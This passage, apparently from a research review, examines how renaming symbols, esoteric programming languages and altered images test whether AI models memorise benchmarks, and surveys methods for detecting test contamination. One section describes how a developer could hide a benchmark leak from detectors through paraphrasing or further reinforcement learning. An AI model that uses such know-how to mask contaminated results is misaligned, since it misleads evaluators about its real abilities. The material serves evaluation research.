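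A model might still remember general strategies for well-known families of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight families from their structure alone. It identified Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, even when every name was random. But its total fell by seven tasks both on the families it recognised (from 104 to 97) and on those it never did (from 141 to 134). If recognition had helped, the total should have fallen less on the families it recognised, so its success on the renamed tasks doesn't seem to depend on recognising the puzzle.

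These figures include some random variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more tasks in one family with random names than with meaningful ones, although random names should not make a task easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so some of its remaining drop in score may come from running out of tokens.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed more and more of the symbols in Blocksworld, a family of problems about stacking blocks. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The problems' structure and shortest solutions stayed the same, and the model never refused to try. More of its plans contained badly written actions or actions that the rules didn't allow at that point, which suggests it had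 trouble keeping track of unfamiliar symbols.

### The choice of new names matters

If a score fell only because the model could no longer use what it remembered or knew, any set of names that hid the original meaning should lower it by about the same amount. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested three kinds of name. The researchers gave models the formal rules of 35 games, including chess and draughts, and asked what the position would be after five turns. The models only had to apply the rules, not play well. The table shows how often they got the whole position right.

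| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered terms | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Dictionary words reduced every model's performance the most. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' ordinary meanings conflict with the rules of the game. But the words were neutral nouns such as "chair" and "forest", so they were misleading only in that they had nothing to do with the game.

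Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points lower with dictionary words than with random strings. All three disguises hide the original names, so that difference must come from the new names themselves. A tester who had used only dictionary words would have measured a fall of 21 points and might have attributed it all to the model's familiarity with the games. With random strings, the mildest disguise, the fall was 9 points, so familiarity can explain at most that much. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct positions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings than with the original names (0.90 against 0.87).

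Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, deliberately created this conflict. They gave models short programs, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the variables' final values. One version replaced the usual symbols with unfamiliar ones from an ancient Caucasian script. Another swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so the model had to treat "+" as subtraction. The table shows accuracy on human-written programs.

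| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Tokenisation can't explain this pattern. A typical program took 81 tokens with either the usual or the exchanged meanings and 142 with the unfamiliar symbols, yet the unfamiliar symbols lowered scores much less than the exchanged meanings did. Most of the models also scored nearly perfectly on a separate test of whether they could read the formal rules. Their main difficulty was evidently applying a new meaning to a symbol they already knew.

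Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on long, computer-generated programs fell from 69% to 47% with unfamiliar symbols and to 39% with exchanged meanings. The unfamiliar symbols roughly doubled the programs' length in tokens, so tokenisation may have contributed to the first drop.

This complicates the results for respelled languages. Khouja and colleagues reuse each language's own letters, so their disguise is more like swapping the meanings of "+" and "−" than inventing new symbols. A model that recognises some Turkish in the respelled text might be misled by it. Some of the larger falls in score for well-known languages could therefore happen because the model's knowledge of the language misleads it, as well as because that knowledge no longer helps.

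### Names chosen to cause failure

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small model to find names that would make planning fail. With ordinary names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of tasks that involved fetching a key and opening a locked door. It solved 73% when the names were random English words and 14% when they were the ones the small model found. The 14% comes from a deliberate search for bad inputs, so the 73% is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary disguise.

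The researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each strange name meant in a simpler task, in which it had to reach a particular object. It recovered most of the meanings, and when they rewrote the tasks using its translations, it planned well again. So it understood the disguised tasks well enough to solve them, at least in two steps. This is good evidence that the model didn't simply fail to read the task, but it doesn't show that its planning doesn't depend on familiar words, because the translation restored them.

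### When the disguise adds work

Borah and colleagues report some of the largest drops in score for strong models. GPT-5 fell from 98% to 56% when logic questions were disguised. They conclude that models rely on surface patterns, but their disguises often change more than the form of a question.

In the direction puzzles, a walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes a walk with six legs, some of which cancel out. The destination is the same, but the solver has more steps to track and more chances to make a mistake. In some of the number series, a hash function replaces each number with a 32-character code that nobody can reverse by ordinary reasoning. A model has to recognise the codes of small numbers from memory, so this version may require more memorisation than the original.

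Disguising some of the family puzzles also changes their meaning. One replaces "father" with the grandfather's only son, but a child has two grandfathers, and the only son of the mother's father is an uncle. Another replaces a person's brother with the husband of their sister-in-law, but she could be their wife's sister, whose husband may not be the person's brother. Two students scored up to 99% on the original and disguised questions, so most of the questions must be answerable. But two careful students can't show whether the disguised versions are equally difficult. Khouja and colleagues needed 172 randomly assigned participants to estimate that.

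Borah and colleagues also ran a detector of memorised text on Llama 3.1 8B and got higher readings for the disguised questions. They take this as a sign that the model relies on memory more when a question is disguised. But the disguised questions were newly written, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them, and the detector may have been responding to their style.

### A score for memorisation

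Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, proposed a way to put a number on memorisation. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what the characters say. The score is

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 80 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.80, its consistency is 50/80 = 0.625, and its score is 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30. That is the same as the share of all puzzles that it solved only in their original form, (80 − 50)/100.

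Multiplying by accuracy keeps the score low for a model that solves almost nothing, but random errors also produce a positive score. If a model has an independent chance *p* of solving each version of a puzzle, its consistency is *p* and its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*). For a model that is right 80% of the time, that is 0.16, about half of the 0.30 in the example. The expected score is highest when *p* is 0.5, where it reaches 0.25. A score should therefore count as evidence of memorisation only if it is well above *p*(1 − *p*).

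Some of the results pass that test easily. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, so they knew which items the models had seen. On training puzzles with eight characters, scores reached about 0.5. Changing a character's statement, which also changes the solution, generally raised the score more than changing the wording. The models evidently handled new phrasing better than a new logical problem. Changing a statement isn't a transformation in the sense used here.

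When the puzzle said that knights always lie and knaves tell the truth, the models got almost everything wrong. This change produced the highest memorisation score, about 0.8 for Llama 3 8B. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new definition, much as other models kept treating "+" as addition. They don't think stored puzzles explain the result. A high memorisation score can therefore come from a general association rather than memory of particular items.

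Memorisation also didn't prevent the models from learning to reason. Training on puzzles with a given number of characters generally improved accuracy on unseen puzzles with more or fewer characters. As Llama 3 8B's training continued, it memorised more puzzles, but it also solved a larger share of the altered versions of puzzles it had answered correctly. Proof that a model memorised some items therefore doesn't show that it can't work out new ones.

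### The same problem in a strange programming language

Testers can also reduce help from familiar examples by asking for the answer in an unusual programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) asks for solutions to 80 programming problems in deliberately odd languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. These languages are between 340 and more than 60,000 times rarer than Python on the code-sharing site GitHub. Models solved all the problems in mainstream languages but at most 11.2% in the odd ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points.

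A model can understand a problem perfectly and still be unable to write Brainfuck, although the developers describe this as a test of genuine reasoning. The errors are some evidence that the languages themselves were an obstacle. In the rarest languages, most failures were programs that wouldn't compile, so the models hadn't mastered the basic grammar. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which are less rare, the programs usually compiled but did the wrong thing. Neither kind of failure shows that a model had memorised its Python solutions.

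The low scores are also out of date for models that can use tools. The version of *EsoLang-Bench* presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 reported that agents did two to three times better when they could run their programs and see the results. *The Metaprogramming Reflex*, a blog post from June 2026, summarises a later test of six coding agents in four of the languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. These agents could run code any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

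Instead of writing Brainfuck directly, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate it, then ran and corrected those programs. When the testers banned this method, success rates fell by as much as 63 percentage points. The agents were converting the problem into a familiar form, as Opus 4.6 does when it decodes a cipher before answering. Their success with this method shows that they can solve the problems and produce working Brainfuck, even though writing it directly is much harder for them.

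## Can altered questions reveal that a test leaked into the training data?

A lower score on disguised questions can have several causes besides memorised answers, so researchers who suspect a leak look for more specific signs. Some of their methods work well on models they contaminated on purpose but are harder to trust on models whose training data is secret. A developer who wants to hide a leak can also defeat many of these methods.

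### How a test leaks

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by which precautions fail to prevent them. In the most direct kind, the test question reaches the training data word for word, paraphrased, translated or in a new format. Keeping the test private prevents this, but it doesn't help if the source material is public, as with private questions about published medical case reports. An agent may also find the answers while taking the test, in which case the leak didn't come through the training data.

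Leaks can be accidental. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that a web crawl may pick up online discussions that restate test questions. A developer may also train on text written by another language model, some of which may closely resemble a benchmark.

Developers usually check for leaks by searching the training data for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, that also appear in the test. Rewriting a question defeats this search. One of Lan and colleagues' examples is a school maths problem about six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. Their paraphrase changes the owner, the nouns and the sentences, but the average book still has 12 × 80 / 6 = 160 pages. A search for long n-grams would find almost no overlap between the two versions, and a search for short ones would flag a lot of unrelated text, because phrases like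 "how many pages" are common.

According to Angulo and colleagues, Shuo Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that rephrased test questions got past n-gram filters and that training on them raised a model with 13 billion weights to GPT-4's level. Yang and colleagues also proposed a better search based on similarity of meaning, but it requires the training data. Outsiders rarely have that data, so for most models they can only study how the model responds.

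### Shuffling the order of the questions

A public benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. A language model assigns a probability to every token, and adding up the logarithms gives a log-probability for a whole text. The researchers split the file into sections, shuffle the questions within each section many times, and calculate

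*s* = log-probability of the original order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders.

In a clean model, *s* should average zero across the sections. If it is reliably above zero, the model has probably memorised the order.

To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most of them cut to about 1,000 questions. They included each set between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

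The main advantage is a known false-alarm rate. If a tester sets the threshold at 1%, the test will wrongly flag about 1% of clean models, provided the original order was random. Oren and colleagues shuffled their own test sets beforehand to ensure this. Even a clean model might assign a higher probability to a published file that groups similar questions together than to a shuffled version.

The tester also needs token probabilities for long passages, which many commercial services don't provide. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that the method can detect only a leak of the whole file. It misses paraphrased questions, copies in another layout, and questions that leaked one at a time.

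### Adding other questions from the same test

CoDeC, a method from the chip company Nvidia, also uses token probabilities but doesn't depend on the order of the file. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, first measure how probable a model finds a test question on its own. They then put another question from the same test in front of it and measure again. For a question *x*, the change is

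Δ(*x*) = average log-probability with the extra question − average log-probability without it.

When a model hasn't trained on a test, the extra question usually raises the probability by showing the model the test's format and style. A model that has already trained on the test has little to learn from another example, and the example may interfere with its recall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions for which the extra question lowers the probability, making Δ negative.

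Across 13 models with known training data, the scores separated training sets from newer datasets with an AUROC of 99.9%, where 50% is guessing. The best of three older methods reached 89.6%. Zawalski and colleagues got stronger evidence by training models further on particular datasets. Each dataset's score rose above 90% every time, and since the dataset itself hadn't changed, its subject and style can't explain the increase.

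CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text as well as with particular questions. After a model was trained on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. Zawalski and colleagues therefore say a high score doesn't prove that the test was in the training data. Because some unseen datasets score as high as 60%, they treat anything above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models.

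*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 45.9% for Qwen3-4B on the competition maths set MATH, compared with 14.9% for the older Pythia-1.4B, and infers that Qwen can solve much of the test by recall. But Qwen's score is well below the warning level, and it measures changes in probability, not correct answers.

Their results also show how CoDeC could miss a leak. They made a version of the school maths set GSM8K that keeps the word problems but redefines addition and the other operations in the prompt. Qwen3-4B's CoDeC score fell from 28.2% to zero and Falcon3-3B's from 78.1% to zero, although changing the test can't erase a model's memory of the word problems. The scores probably fell because every item now contains unfamiliar definitions in the same format, so seeing one item makes the next much easier to predict, and this effect outweighs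 any sign of memory.

### Changing a picture so that the answer changes

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, tested models that answer questions about images. In one example, a photograph shows a road with a speed-limit sign, and the correct answer is 35 from the options 25, 35 and 45. They then generate a nearly identical scene where the sign reads 45. A model that reads the sign should now answer 45, while one that memorised the original may still answer 35. This isn't a transformation in the sense used here, because the right answer changes.

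They produce each altered question in four steps:

1. They pick one of the wrong options at random to be the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of an image that would make it correct.
3. An image generator follows the description and an outline of the original picture, which keeps the layout the same.
4. People discard any result that doesn't have one clear answer.

This left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, and about a third of the 1,500 in MMStar, a broader test of visual reasoning. The method flags a model that scores lower on the altered questions than on the originals. It needs only the model's answers, but it assumes that the altered questions are no harder and that nobody could answer them without the image.

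To find out whether it works, Park and colleagues contaminated two open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, by training them on the tests for one, two or three passes. In some runs they updated the models' own weights. In others they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead. These are some of the results for RealWorldQA:

| Model | Training on the test | Original images | Altered images | Difference (points) |
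|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 52.1% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| | LoRA, 1 pass | 62.7% | 51.4% | −11.4 |
| | LoRA, 3 passes | 79.6% | 44.8% | −34.8 |
| | Own weights, 1 pass | 56.4% | 53.0% | −3.4 |
| | Own weights, 3 passes | 70.7% | 51.8% | −18.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 70.5% | 71.4% | +0.9 |
| | LoRA, 1 pass | 79.3% | 65.0% | −14.3 |
| | LoRA, 3 passes | 88.9% | 61.6% | −27.3 |
| | Own weights, 1 pass | 74.8% | 46.8% | −28.0 |
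| | Own weights, 3 passes | 85.2% | 46.6% | −38.6 |

Both clean models did slightly better on the altered images, and every contaminated version did worse. The same was true on MMStar, and for a larger LLaVA model on RealWorldQA. The method also worked when the researchers trained on questions that GPT-4o had reworded, although the evidence was sometimes weak. After one LoRA pass on reworded RealWorldQA questions, Qwen's score fell by 0.9 points, or four questions out of 440.

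On MMStar, the clean LLaVA model's score rose from 37.8% on the original images to 69.3% on the altered ones, so the altered questions must be much easier. Park and colleagues observed that the generated images often make the important detail larger or clearer. Easier questions make false alarms unlikely, but a model with a mild leak might also improve on them and go undetected.

Contaminated models also did worse than clean ones on the altered images, by almost 12 points for LLaVA after three LoRA passes on RealWorldQA. They may have been giving memorised answers, or heavy training on a few hundred questions may have damaged their vision skills generally. Counting how often their wrong answers matched the correct answer for the original image would help distinguish these explanations.

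### Why it helps to know the truth

Because Park and colleagues contaminated the models themselves, they could count the method's missed leaks and false alarms. They also tested GPT-4o, which scored about four points higher on the altered images. They assumed that GPT-4o was uncontaminated and took the higher score as support for the method, but the score can't confirm both that the model was uncontaminated and that the method works. If the method had flagged GPT-4o, nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether it was right.

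Older methods also showed weaknesses when tested on models known to be contaminated. One replaces the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, which should make a question easier for a model that understands it. On MMStar, this method missed all six contaminated versions of LLaVA in the main comparison. Park and colleagues report that order shuffling failed too, but one passage in their paper describes it as shuffling the answer options. Oren and colleagues shuffle whole questions. Fine-tuning also usually presents questions in random order, so these models may have had no fixed order to memorise.

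Most of this contamination was heavy and came at the end of training, unlike an accidental leak into a huge web crawl. In a more realistic test, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 training examples, so that it made up about 0.1% of the data, and trained LLaVA for one pass. LLaVA then scored 51.8% on the original images and 50.0% on the altered ones. The method counts any drop as a detection, but this drop amounts to eight questions and could easily be chance. The leak also hadn't raised the model's score on the original test.

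### Making the model answer without reasoning

A model that reasons well can score equally well on memorised and new questions, so comparing its scores may not reveal a leak. Lan and colleagues therefore make the model give its final answer immediately. A memorised answer helps only with the original questions, so they compare the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on reference questions that need the same steps but have new wording and numbers. For example, a problem about books becomes one about five notebooks in a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer changes to 270.

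One test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers say they trained it on the training questions from GSM8K and MATH. When allowed to reason, the model solved 95.8% of the original GSM8K questions and 96.2% of the reference questions, so there was no sign of memorization. Without reasoning, it solved 42.3% of the paraphrased GSM8K questions and 33.2% of the reference questions. On MATH, it solved 49.3% of the originals, 43.1% of the paraphrases and 31.3% of the reference questions. Rewording evidently reduced the model's advantage over the reference questions but did not remove it.

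The new numbers might be harder to work with without reasoning. To check, the researchers tested the model without reasoning on GSM1K, a set of similar problems published after the model's training. It solved 23.3% of the originals and 22.2% of the renumbered versions, so new numbers alone made little difference. The researchers also trained two Qwen models on six paraphrases of half of a test. The method flagged that half but not the held-out half.

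The method can work with answers alone, although token probabilities make it more sensitive. The tester has to be able to stop the model from reasoning. Lan and colleagues did this by instructing GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 not to reason, which worked more than 90% of the time, but they warn that such instructions may stop working as companies train models to reason step by step.

They report each result as a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1, calculated from the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy:

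B = 1 / (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*), confidence = B / (B + 1).

Here *e* is about 2.718, and the formula applies when *p* is below 1/*e*. For *p* = 0.05, B is about 2.5 and the confidence is about 0.71. This confidence is the highest probability of a leak that the evidence could support if a leak and no leak had seemed equally likely beforehand, though it is easy to misread as the probability itself.

The confidence score doesn't measure how severe a leak is, because it also depends on the number of questions. One contaminated model was ten points more accurate on the original questions than on the altered ones with both 100 and 1,000 questions, but the confidence rose from 0.79 to 1.00.

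On MATH-500, a selection from MATH, GPT-4o solved 38.0% of the original questions and 32.9% of the reference questions without reasoning, which gives a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 solved 39.6% and 37.6%, which gives a confidence of 0.55. GPT-4o's result is good evidence that it had some advantage on the published questions. Lan and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion about GPT-5.1's training data.

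### How a developer could hide a leak

Paraphrasing can hide a leak, and ordinary training methods may also do so. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated with half the questions from each of six reasoning tests. The detectors had to distinguish those questions from the other half. The ten did not include order shuffling, CoDeC or Lan and colleagues' method.

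The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to reason by training it on worked solutions. Including solutions to the test questions raised its average score by 8.8 points more than clean training did. Some detectors detected this contamination, the best with an AUROC of 89%. The researchers then gave the model reinforcement learning on clean questions, which is a normal next step for a developer. The best detector's AUROC fell to 80%, and that of a simple detector based on the probability of the model's responses fell from 75% to 61%. With more of this training, the simple detectors performed close to chance.

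The model's scores stayed about 7 points too high, so the leaked questions were still affecting its results. Wang and colleagues traced the detector's decline mainly to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one training step can change a model. The simple detector lost 14 points with clipping but only 2 without it.

They also contaminated models that could already reason, by training them on worked solutions to the test questions as a final step. A Llama model from DeepSeek improved from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing. The training had raised the probability of the model's responses about as much for unseen questions from the same tests as for leaked ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how to solve that type of problem instead of memorising particular solutions. If so, part of the improvement may be real but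 narrow skill.

A detector can still work after reinforcement learning. Lan and colleagues' two Qwen models had gone through it after training on worked solutions, and the method still flagged them. But nobody has yet run all the methods on the same contaminated models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Old questions differ from new ones anyway

A detector can also report a leak that didn't happen. Many studies test detectors by comparing text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it. Braun describes work by Das and colleagues, who found that a classifier could often separate the two groups without using the model, because newer text covers different topics in a different style. A detector might therefore do well on these tests by recognising the age of the text. CoDeC's 99.9% also comes from comparing training data with newer datasets, so such differences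 may have contributed to it.

Braun proposes that without a leak, someone who sees only the text of a question should be unable to guess which group it came from. The surest way to achieve this is to divide one pool of questions at random before training and put half into the training data, as Wang and colleagues did. Outsiders can't do that with a finished model, so their next best option is to commission a new test that closely matches the old one. GSM1K was commissioned to match GSM8K in this way, but few benchmarks have such a counterpart.

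Braun's own detector looks for signs of memory in a model's internal activity. One result seemed significant at first (*p* = 0.0075), but the *p*-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in correcting for differences between the two sets of text. The detector also missed the contamination in models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. Braun leaves open whether models carry an internal sign of familiarity that such a detector could find.

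### What a positive or negative result supports

| Method | What a positive result supports | What a negative result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Order shuffling | The model saw the questions in their published order, if that order was arbitrary | Paraphrased or reordered copies, and files seen only once or twice |
| CoDeC | The model trained on the test or on very similar text | Leaked questions surrounded by new text in a repeated format |
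| Altered images | The model's answers depend on the original images, if the altered ones are no harder | Mild leaks, especially if the altered questions are easier |
| Answers without reasoning | The model has an advantage on the published questions that new numbers remove | Small leaks in short tests, and models that can't be stopped from reasoning |

A positive result doesn't show how much a leak raised the model's score. Qwen2.5-Math had clearly trained on GSM8K questions, but it did just as well on new ones when allowed to reason, so its score was a fair measure of its skill at such problems. LLaVA, by contrast, scored 79.6% on RealWorldQA after training on the test, 27 points higher than before. To estimate the increase, a tester has to compare scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty under normal conditions, with reasoning allowed.

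A negative result is most convincing when the tester has shown that the method can detect a leak of the suspected kind and size in a similar model. Park and colleagues' results would be much more reassuring about a small vision model whose developer might have fine-tuned it on the whole test than about a large commercial model that might have been trained once on a paraphrase of each question from a web crawl.

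## What do inverted colours and other image changes reveal?

Testers can change the form of images as well as text. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a tester inverts its colours, and a grid puzzle can appear as a picture or as rows of numbers. Tests like these have shown that models depend on familiar colours, on the standard answers to well-known pictures and on the way a puzzle is written down. They provide much less evidence about whether a model has stored particular images.

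### Inverting colours

A typical digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Colour inversion replaces every number *v* with 255 − *v*. A crimson pixel with the values (200, 30, 60) becomes (55, 225, 195), which is turquoise. Inversion also swaps light and dark, as in a photographic negative, so black becomes white. Inverting the image a second time restores the original exactly.

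Inverting an image's colours changes the correct answer to some questions, such as "What colour is the bus?", but not to others, such as "What animal is this?"

Image classifiers sort images into a fixed list of categories. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on ordinary images, then tested them on new images and on the negatives of those images.

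| Who or what was tested | Ordinary images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| Same, with shifted and mirrored digits added to training | 99.3% | 12.4% |
| Classifier, animals and vehicles (deepest network) | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Classifier, traffic signs in colour | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Classifier, traffic signs in grey | 98.1% | 12.3% |
| People, traffic signs in colour | 98.5% | 97.3% |
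| People, traffic signs in grey | 98.0% | 96.4% |

Random guessing would score about 4% on the signs and 10% on the digits. Only ten people took part, and they could identify the signs by shape because they had a chart of the sign types. Even so, their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, while the classifiers' fell by about 86.

The classifier trained on grey signs failed just as badly, so reversing light and dark must be enough to cause the failure. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the animal and vehicle classifier did better because its training images were more varied. Birds, for example, appeared in many colours, whereas traffic signs of one type look much alike. Shifting and mirroring the digits added a different kind of variety and lowered accuracy on negatives.

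When the researchers trained the finished classifiers further on negatives, accuracy on negatives rose with the number of examples. Accuracy on ordinary images fell, but the extra training used only negatives, so the result doesn't show that a classifier must lose accuracy on one kind of image to gain it on the other.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that training pushes networks to memorise their inputs. Their experiment can't show that inversion exposes memorised images, because the test images weren't in the training data and the classifiers still recognised the ordinary versions. A direct test would invert images that a model had trained on and similar ones that it hadn't, then check whether accuracy fell further on the first group. The 2017 results do show that the classifiers depended on familiar colours and shading.

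### Does training on one change help with another?

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known classifiers on twelve kinds of altered image. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. The classifiers did about as well as people on greyscale images and on images with each colour swapped for its opposite. They did worse than people on the other changes, including rotation, blurring and added noise. One classifier labelled almost every very noisy image "bottle", much as GPT-4 produced famous quotations when it couldn't decode a cipher.

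The colour results look much better than those for negatives, but the two studies used different networks and training images. Greyscale conversion also keeps light areas light and dark areas dark, while inversion swaps them.

The researchers then trained new networks on altered images. A network trained on one kind of change beat people on that kind, but usually gained little on the others and sometimes got worse. The clearest case involved uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but networks trained on every change except one of them scored only 11% to 14% on the one left out, where guessing would score 6%. A network trained on the omitted noise scored over 70%.

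The same could happen to a developer who adds ciphers to safety training one at a time. But Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual safety training carried over to languages it didn't include, so the noise results may not apply to text.

### Recolouring images for vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images along with text and can answer questions about them. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested 32 such models on several colour tasks, including one on robustness to recolouring. For that task, they chose 493 images with questions whose answers don't depend on colour, such as how many objects of some kind are present. They recoloured three regions in turn: the whole image, the object in the question, and the largest area unrelated to the question.

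They recoloured each region by shifting its hue 90°, 180° or 270° around the colour wheel, which isn't the same as inverting its colours. A 180° shift turns the crimson pixel (200, 30, 60) into (30, 200, 170), which is similar to its negative. But black and white don't change, so the image keeps much more of its original light and shade than a negative does.

Each image therefore has nine recoloured versions. A model gets credit only if it answers the original and all nine versions correctly.

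| Model | Robustness, direct answer | Robustness, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% | – |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% | – |

GPT-4o's rise of almost 24 points looks surprising, since reasoning doesn't change the image. Liang and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model more confident in correct answers. The rise could also come from the scoring rule, which requires correct answers on all ten versions of an image. If a model had the same independent chance *p* of answering each version correctly, it would get all ten right with probability *p*^10. A score of 46.2% then corresponds to *p* = 0.926, and 69.9% to *p* = 0.965, so an improvement of about four percentage points per question, for any reason, could produce the whole rise. This is only an illustration, because a model's errors on ten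 versions of one image will tend to occur together. But the score mixes sensitivity to colour with ordinary mistakes in counting or judging positions.

The direct-answer prompt also required models to reply with a single letter and no explanation. That restriction may account for part of the low score, as with GPT-4's letter-by-letter decoding of ciphers.

*Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) accounts for chance errors better. It tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Qwen model on biomedical images in six colour schemes, and on the same grey image repeated six times. Only variation beyond what the repeated grey images produce counts as an effect of colour.

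### When removing colour helps

Liang and colleagues also converted the images in their other tasks to greyscale. Most of these tasks involve questions about colour, so accuracy usually fell. But most models improved on two tasks. In one, they had to judge whether two areas in an optical illusion were the same colour, and in the other they had to find or count camouflaged things, such as seahorses among similar-looking plants. The colours in both tasks are meant to mislead, so removing them removes a distraction.

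In most of these tasks, converting the image to greyscale deletes the information that the question asks for, so an improvement is more informative than a fall. It shows that the model could extract the answer from the remaining light and shade, but that the colours had misled it. Small improvements in the task based on colour-blindness tests probably mean less, since most open models scored under 30% there even in full colour, not far above guessing.

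GPT-4o and the other models in the main comparison are now old. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) tested newer ones. In one task, models had to estimate the colour temperature of the light, in kelvins (K), from an image of a standard 24-patch colour chart that photographers use for calibration. When random patches replaced the standard ones, GPT-5.4's typical error rose from 715 K to 1,417 K and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1,056 K to 1,793 K.

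The chart is common in training data, and the paper treats the larger errors after its replacement as a sign that the models had benefited from knowing it. The models probably did benefit, but using that knowledge is a legitimate way to solve the problem. An orange patch could be an orange object in white light or a white object in orange light, and only someone who knows the object's true colour can tell which. Replacing the chart removed that information, so a person who had memorised the chart should do worse too.

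### Illusions with a real difference

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal to people because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Vision-language models often correctly answer that the two are equal. They may have compared the circles, or recognised the illusion and recalled the standard answer.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a test called VI-Probe to separate these explanations. It starts from 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation, and makes four versions of each:

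- The original illusion, usually with two equal things that look different.
- An altered illusion, in which the two things really are different.
- A control for the original, without the misleading pattern (the surrounding circles, in the Ebbinghaus case).
- A control for the altered version, also without the pattern.

As with Park and colleagues' edited photographs, the alteration changes the right answer. For each image, a model has to answer correctly both when asked whether the two things are the same and when asked whether they are different. The table adds up each model's scores on the original and altered images.

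| Model | Illusion: original | Illusion: altered | Sum | Control: original | Control: altered | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96 | 96.6% | 52.2% | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 96 | 92.1% | 50.2% | 142 |
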